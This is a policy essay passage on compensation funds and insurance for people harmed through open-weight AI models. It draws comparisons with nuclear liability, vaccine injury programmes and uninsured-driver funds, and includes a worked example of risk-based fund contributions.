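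The scheme itself does little to reward safety because its second layer charges all large reactors equally, so a careful operator pays as much as a careless one (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But operators have other reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions and the government can shut down a dangerous one. They also have a reason to care about each other's safety, because each may have to pay for the others' accidents. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. An AI developer that releases weights doesn't lose the model when someone misuses it, and no regulator can switch off the copies, so equal charges would be more dangerous in AI.

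### Vaccine injuries

The US vaccine injury programme pays people whether or not a manufacturer was at fault. According to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs it, the money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25. The programme pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, with no fixed limit on medical expenses or lost wages.

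Someone claiming a vaccine injury files a petition against the government in the Court of Federal Claims. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination, for example, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* notes that people whose injuries are not in the table, or appear outside its time limits, must prove that the vaccine caused them.

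The tax gives manufacturers no reason to make a vaccine safer, because it depends only on the number of doses and how many diseases each dose prevents. To keep vaccines safe, the government relies instead on testing them before approval and monitoring them afterwards. Claimants can also turn down the programme's award and sue the manufacturer, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

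A separate American programme covers vaccines and drugs used in emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic. It has no comparable tax and generally requires strong scientific evidence of causation. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, fewer than 2%. Some of the others failed because people applied too late or did not send medical records, so the evidence rules alone do not explain the low rate. Still, the programme shows that a fund can exist for years and pay very few people.

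### Uninsured drivers

Every EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Motor insurers usually fund it and pass the cost on to insured drivers. The body must pay at least as much as compulsory insurance would. Since December 2023, the EU minimum cover for injuries has been 1.3 million euros per victim or 6.45 million per accident. Britain has a similar body, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, with no upper limit for injuries.

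Funds that compensate victims of uninsured drivers can pay even when the driver meant to cause harm. In *Gardner v. Moore* (1984), an uninsured driver had deliberately run down a pedestrian, and Britain's highest court held that the Motor Insurers' Bureau had to compensate the victim. A similar fund for AI could pay victims of deliberate attacks that use open-weight models, who are the most likely to have no other source of compensation.

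Motor insurance preserves incentives to take care better than the nuclear and vaccine schemes do. Insured drivers pay more if they have a bad record. The fund that compensates victims of uninsured drivers can recover its money from those drivers, who may also be fined or lose their licence. But the fund's claim does little to deter an uninsured driver with no assets, just as a victim's claim does little to deter someone who releases a model and has no money to pay damages.

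Motor insurance may already protect some victims of open-weight models. According to the notes to the German bill, when a self-driving car causes an accident, the owner's insurer can pay the victim first, then seek the money from the car's manufacturer. The victim would not have to show which part of the software failed, and the insurer could recover from the manufacturer even if the fault lay in an exempt model.

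### Whom to charge when the release is free

A tax modeled on the vaccine tax would charge for each download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than three million downloads a month, so a tax of 75 cents per download would raise at least $27 million a year. But people could avoid the tax by sharing copies of the weights, and a student whose small model was downloaded 100,000 times would owe $75,000.

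A fund could instead charge large developers after a disaster, as the nuclear scheme does. If 20 developers each promised to pay up to 500 million dollars, they could cover 10 billion dollars of harm without paying anything beforehand. These promises would be less reliable than those of nuclear operators, who own plants that cannot leave the country. Z.ai's revenue in 2025, for example, was about a fifth of the 500 million dollars it would be promising. Developers of closed models might also object to paying for harm caused by their competitors' releases, though they would gain a reason to press those competitors to be careful.

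Cloud providers are easier to find, and a levy on the computing power they rent out would raise money from businesses that run Chinese models as well as American ones. It would miss anyone who runs a model on their own computer, and it would charge a weather forecasting company at the same rate as one running a dangerous model. A levy on integrators would be more precise because they know which models they use, and they could include the cost in their prices. This seems the best way to fund compensation for accidents involving commercial products. Attackers who run a model directly would contribute nothing under either levy, so if the fund also covered deliberate attacks, integrators would have to pay for crimes unconnected with their products.

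The remaining option is to fund compensation through taxes. Tran questions whether the public should underwrite private technological risks when the technology, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. Defenders of open release say it benefits the public. If they are right, it is reasonable for the public to bear some of the cost when a release goes wrong. Volunteers also wouldn't have to pay into a tax-funded scheme, but the scheme by itself would not discourage dangerous releases.

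Foreign developers that release their models freely would largely avoid paying into an American fund. The fund could charge Moonshot on its American sales, but would struggle to collect from a Chinese laboratory that did no business in the United States and only posted its weights online. Levies on cloud providers and integrators would raise money from some users of that laboratory's models, so victims would still be paid, but the laboratory itself would have no more reason to be careful.

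An international fund could in theory charge everyone. The nuclear industry has one, under a convention adopted in 1997 that did not come into force until 2015. After an accident in the United States, it would add at most about 57 million dollars in compensation. Tran sees rivalry between governments as a serious obstacle to a similar fund for AI.

### Deciding which harms count

A fund that required victims to identify the model and prove that it caused their loss would repeat one of the main problems with suing. Motor funds require the victim of a hit-and-run to show that an unidentified vehicle caused the injury, but the victim does not need to know its make or owner. An AI fund could likewise pay anyone harmed through an AI model without requiring them to identify the model.

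It would often be hard to show even that a model was involved. A car leaves tyre marks and broken glass, but malware written by a model may look like malware written by a person. Investigators might find the model on a seized laptop, or recognise an attack carried out faster than people could manage, but many attackers would leave no such evidence.

The fund could use a table of presumptions, as the vaccine programme does. If an insulin pump with dosing software gave a fatal overdose, the fund could presume that the software was responsible unless there was evidence of another cause. This works for accidents that follow a recognisable pattern, but it is less suitable for new kinds of attack, because officials can only list harms they have thought of and a generous list would attract false claims. EU law lets motor funds refuse many claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles, partly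 because such claims are easy to invent.

For deliberate attacks, it might be simpler to compensate people by type of harm. A fund for patients injured when someone shuts down a hospital's computers could pay them without establishing whether the attacker used Kimi K3, Claude or no AI at all. It would cost more because it would also cover attacks without AI, but it seems fairer to pay two patients with the same injury the same amount. However, developers would have a good argument against funding it alone.

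### What insurers offer and exclude

By 2025, insurers were both selling AI cover and trying to limit it. Tran notes that major insurers were piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. One policy, sold through the start-up Armilla and backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers businesses against claims that arise because an AI tool performed worse than expected. This suits an integrator whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers. No insurer appears to have advertised a policy for people who publish model weights.

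AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI. Under one of them, an ordinary business liability policy does not cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI. An integrator with this exclusion might be unable to pay a victim who wins in court.

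Insurers are particularly worried that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, because a flaw in a popular open-weight model could appear on the same day in every product built on it. House fires in different towns, by contrast, are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson scheme provides compensation for those, and AI has no equivalent scheme.

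Insurers can also fail. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, describes the 2020 collapse of CBL Insurance, an Irish company that sold policies in several countries. French and Italian customers had no right to compensation. A law requiring AI insurance would therefore also need to provide for insurers that go bankrupt, including foreign ones.

### Compulsory insurance and volunteers

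A requirement to insure before publishing weights would probably end many volunteer releases. No insurer has published a price for such cover, but nuclear insurance gives a rough comparison. A site with a single reactor pays about 1.1 million dollars a year for 500 million dollars of cover, or 0.22%. At that rate, 1 million dollars of cover would cost 2,200 dollars a year. The programmer in the earlier example valued releasing a small model at 2,000 dollars in total, which is less than the first year's premium. The rate for a small model could be lower because it is much less dangerous than a reactor, but an insurer would also have to pay to assess it, and a cautious insurer might refuse to cover software whose users it can't identify.

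Whoever releases a model's weights also cannot withdraw the copies in circulation, so they might need insurance indefinitely. The law could instead require a single payment to cover a fixed period. Claims under the EU directive normally expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear, but few insurers would want to predict how an AI model will be used that far ahead.

A better rule would require insurance only from integrators and large releasers, and let a fund compensate people injured through volunteers' models. Hosts or software foundations could also buy group cover. This would leave out anonymous releasers, who would ignore a duty to insure anyway. Compulsory cover also needs a limit. If the law required $500 million of cover, a catastrophe costing $10 billion would still leave 95% of the loss unpaid.

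### Keeping releasers careful

The main objection to a fund is that it pays victims without deterring anyone. If the fund replaces the right to sue, and every developer pays the same amount, a developer gains nothing by spending money on safety. To address this, contributions can vary with risk, as they do for American banks, which pay more for deposit insurance if regulators judge them to be riskier.

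The earlier example of a careful release shows how this could work. Precautions costing 3 million dollars reduce the expected harm from 8 million to 2 million, and the company expects to gain 4 million from the release. Suppose a fund pays the families in full and nobody can sue the company. The table compares three ways of charging the company before release, in millions of dollars.

| Contribution to the fund | Company's cost without precautions | Company's cost with precautions | What the company does |
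|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 from everyone | 2 | 5 | Releases without precautions |
| The full expected harm | 8 | 5 | Does not release |
| The full expected harm, less a grant of 1.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | Releases with precautions |

The objection is right that a flat contribution encourages carelessness. Charging the company for the full expected harm makes precautions worthwhile but stops the release, as strict liability would. Adding a taxpayer grant allows the release to go ahead and keeps precautions worthwhile, because the company still saves 6 million dollars by spending 3 million on them. The grant is worthwhile if the release benefits other people by more than 1 million dollars. Unlike immunity for careful releasers, this arrangement also pays the 20 families if an attack happens anyway.

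Another advantage of charging before release is that, unlike liability, it works on a developer that could never pay for a disaster. But someone must estimate the risk, and the available tests can miss dangerous abilities. If fund officials misjudge the risk, they would either encourage a harmful release by charging too little or prevent a useful one by charging too much. The estimates would probably be too crude to justify charging volunteers individually, but they might be good enough to distinguish a large company that filtered its training data and tested the model with its safeguards removed from one that did neither.

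A fund can also preserve deterrence by suing the releaser. Like an insurer, it could pay the family at once and take over their claim under the directive. It could afford experts the family could not, and after handling many claims it might notice that the same model was involved in several of them. Against an exempt releaser, though, the fund would have no more rights than the family had and would still have to prove negligence.
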